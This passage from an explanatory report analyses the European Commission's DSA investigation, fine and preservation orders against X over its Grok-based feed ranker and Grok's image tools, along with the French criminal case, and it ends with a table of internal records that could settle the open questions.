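That phrase comes from the full press release, which IT-Online reprinted. Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026) reports it in the same terms. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), a shorter notice of the same decision, doesn't mention the switch. The Technology Express reported the investigation into the chatbot but not the one into ranking, although its article was about the ranking change.

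The Commission was probably referring to the system whose code X had published six days before the Commission acted. It can't have been responding to the launch of "the full power of Grok", which Bier announced two months later. The Commission's wording is as ambiguous as X's own, but this hardly affects the investigation, because a proper risk assessment would have to cover both Phoenix and any Grok labels that affect the feed.

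The Commission said that if its suspicions proved correct, X would have infringed Articles 34, 35 and 42, the last of which deals with risk reports. It did not list Articles 27 or 38. The Commission is therefore asking whether X properly assessed the risks, and its answer may not establish what Grok did to the feed, because X could have skipped the assessment and still launched a harmless ranker.

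Opening formal proceedings lets the Commission interview people, inspect offices and impose interim measures if X doesn't make meaningful changes. It can also accept binding promises from X or decide that X has broken the law. National regulators can no longer pursue the same suspected infringements, but Coimisiún na Meán, the regulator in Ireland, where X has its EU base, is assisting the Commission.

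### The records X has to keep

Before it widened the case, the Commission twice ordered X to preserve evidence. In January 2025 it ordered X to keep internal documents about changes to the design and functioning of its recommender algorithms until the end of that year. In January 2026 it ordered X to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of 2026, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. Such orders bar X from deleting the files, but the Commission still has to request them.

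It isn't clear how much of the ranking software the second order covers. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called it an extension of the earlier order on "algorithms and recommender systems", according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. If it kept that scope, X has to preserve records of the spring launch and of every change to the weights since. If it covers only documents about Grok, X could argue that Phoenix is a separate model that shares Grok's architecture. That argument would be technically reasonable, but awkward because X advertised its new feed as Grok.

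The order expires on 31 December 2026, and the investigation is unlikely to end by then. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, still treated the Grok case as open on 3 December.

The European Commission's case against TikTok suggests what it could eventually decide about X's ranking. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, from November 2026, concerns the "rabbit hole effect", in which a feed leads users deeper into one kind of content. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's objections, which the company can answer before any final decision. The Commission has been investigating X's recommender systems for almost three years and does not appear to have reached this stage.

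### Sexualised images are a separate matter

Most of the public anger at Grok in early 2026 was about its image tools, not ranking. X had added an "edit image" button, and people used it to undress women and children in photographs. Vergnolle reports that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse this way. These complaints don't involve Phoenix, which can't make or edit images, and they would be just as serious if X showed every post in chronological order.

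The Commission said that the risks from Grok's functions "seem to have materialised", exposing people in the EU to serious harm. It did not say this about the switch to a Grok-based recommender, where it is asking whether X assessed the risks properly.

The cases overlap because the feed software can recommend an illegal image to strangers once someone posts it, and the DSA covers the spread of illegal content as well as its creation. Investigators could ask how many people saw these images because X recommended them, and whether the filters that use Grok's labels for adult content were switched on.

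X's risk reports are the best public evidence so far on whether the company met its duties. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

This criticism is strong for the chatbot but weaker for the ranker, because X could have assessed Phoenix under the general heading of recommender systems without naming Grok. The absence of Grok from the reports is a good reason to ask for X's internal assessment of the new ranker, but it doesn't prove that X never made one.

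### The fine had other grounds

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in the first fine under the DSA. The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) lists the three grounds, and eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* explains the law behind them:

- X presented its blue checkmark in a deceptive way.
- Its public archive of advertisements didn't meet the disclosure rules.
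- It obstructed researchers' access to public data.

The Commission did not fine X over ranking. The ranker in the 2025 code used the checkmark as an input, but the Commission objected to what the badge led users to believe about an account. Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026) wrongly attributes the fine to failures to fight disinformation and hate speech, grounds that would have made it much more relevant to the feed.

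The part of the case about data access could still help outsiders study Grok's effects. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will screen researchers' applications faster, provide public data for free and stop using its terms to forbid eligible researchers from collecting that data automatically (scraping). X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

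The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, considered the whole plan insufficient because of its inadequate audit measures. The Commission clarified several points for X to follow and accepted the plan anyway.

Public data would show researchers what people post and how many likes it gets, but not which posts Phoenix considered for a particular viewer or what reactions it predicted. The data would therefore be more useful for studying the platform than for auditing the ranker.

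X is carrying out the plan while asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case. Regnier replied that the Commission enforces its law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case". A ruling on the fine wouldn't decide whether X assessed the risks of its new ranker, because the Commission hasn't made a decision on that for the court to review.

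### The criminal investigation in Paris

The French case began with allegations that X had abused its algorithm and extracted data fraudulently. Morales's *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X* (2026) traces it to complaints from members of parliament. Noude dates its opening to January 2025, while The Technology Express gives February, perhaps because the news came out then.

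Musk denied the allegations in July 2025 and called the case a "politically motivated criminal investigation". The Technology Express also reports that X refused requests for access to its recommendation algorithm. The claim would be important if true, but the site is a weak source because the same article wrongly said that X was abandoning engagement signals.

Police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026, with officers from Europol, the EU's police agency, present. By then the case had grown well beyond ranking. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), which draws on the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, lists allegations that X boosted engagement for far-right extremist content and that the chatbot created sexualised deepfakes and posted Holocaust denial. Only the first allegation concerns the feed. X again described the proceedings as political.

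Prosecutors invited Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, but neither came. On 7 May the prosecutor's office handed the case to investigating judges, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The office asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including X Corp and xAI, under formal investigation. French judges take this step when they see serious evidence against a suspect, before any decision to hold a trial. If the suspects ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant that would also place them under formal investigation.

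The judges don't appear to have put Musk under formal investigation by the end of August. Noude reports that Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was then about to publish a book calling for this.

The book makes it easier for X to argue that the case is political, because a prosecutor was publicly campaigning against a suspect in an open investigation. The complaints from politicians also support that argument. But judges, rather than Brousse, now make the decision, and a politically motivated complaint can still be correct about what X's software did.

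Tampering is also hard to prove. Investigators would need evidence of a deliberate change, such as an instruction to rank certain accounts higher. A feed that favours one side isn't enough, since studies of the older feed suggest that a ranker trained on reactions can produce a political skew by itself.

The complaints also date from early 2025, before X published any code containing Phoenix or Grok's labels. Even a conviction over the original allegations might therefore concern a ranker that X has since replaced. It would be strong evidence of how the company behaves, but would show much less about how the current feed works.

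*La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) relays unconfirmed reports that French magistrates might stop treating X as a host. Hosts are legally protected over what their users post as long as they don't take an active part in selecting or approving it. If magistrates argued that personalised ranking counts as selection, X could become jointly responsible for illegal posts, and so could almost any other platform with a recommended feed. The reports don't establish that anyone has made this argument in court.

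### What internal records could settle

The authorities could ask X for records that would answer several open questions directly.

| Open question | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| What changed in the live feed around 1 April 2026? | Logs of software launches, with the settings before and after |
| Do Grok's labels for reply bait lower scores in the live feed? | The value of the switch that X left out of the public code |
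| Does Grok label one party's posts more harshly? | The labelling prompts and a sample of stored labels |
| Did the new ranker show people more anger or more of one side's posts? | Internal tests comparing it with the old ranker |
| Did X examine the risks before the switch? | Dated risk assessments and the messages about them |
| Did anyone favour particular accounts? | A history of manual changes to the settings and the trained model |

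The Commission says X had to report on Grok functions with a critical impact on its risks before deploying them. The dates of X's risk assessments therefore matter as much as their contents. Even a careful assessment of such a function would be poor evidence of compliance if X wrote it after launching the function or after the Commission opened its case.

The internal tests would be the most useful records for learning how Grok changed the feed. X presumably compared the two rankers before switching everyone over, but the Commission can demand only the records X made. If X never measured anger or political views, its tests can't show how Grok affected them.

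Much of this material may not become public. French judicial investigations are confidential, and the Commission removes business secrets from the decisions it publishes, so outsiders could learn that X had broken the law without seeing the tests behind the decision. Vetted researchers might get some of the same records through Article 40. Bekavac and Mayer find nothing in the article that excludes source code, but applicants would have to show that they need the material to study a systemic risk.
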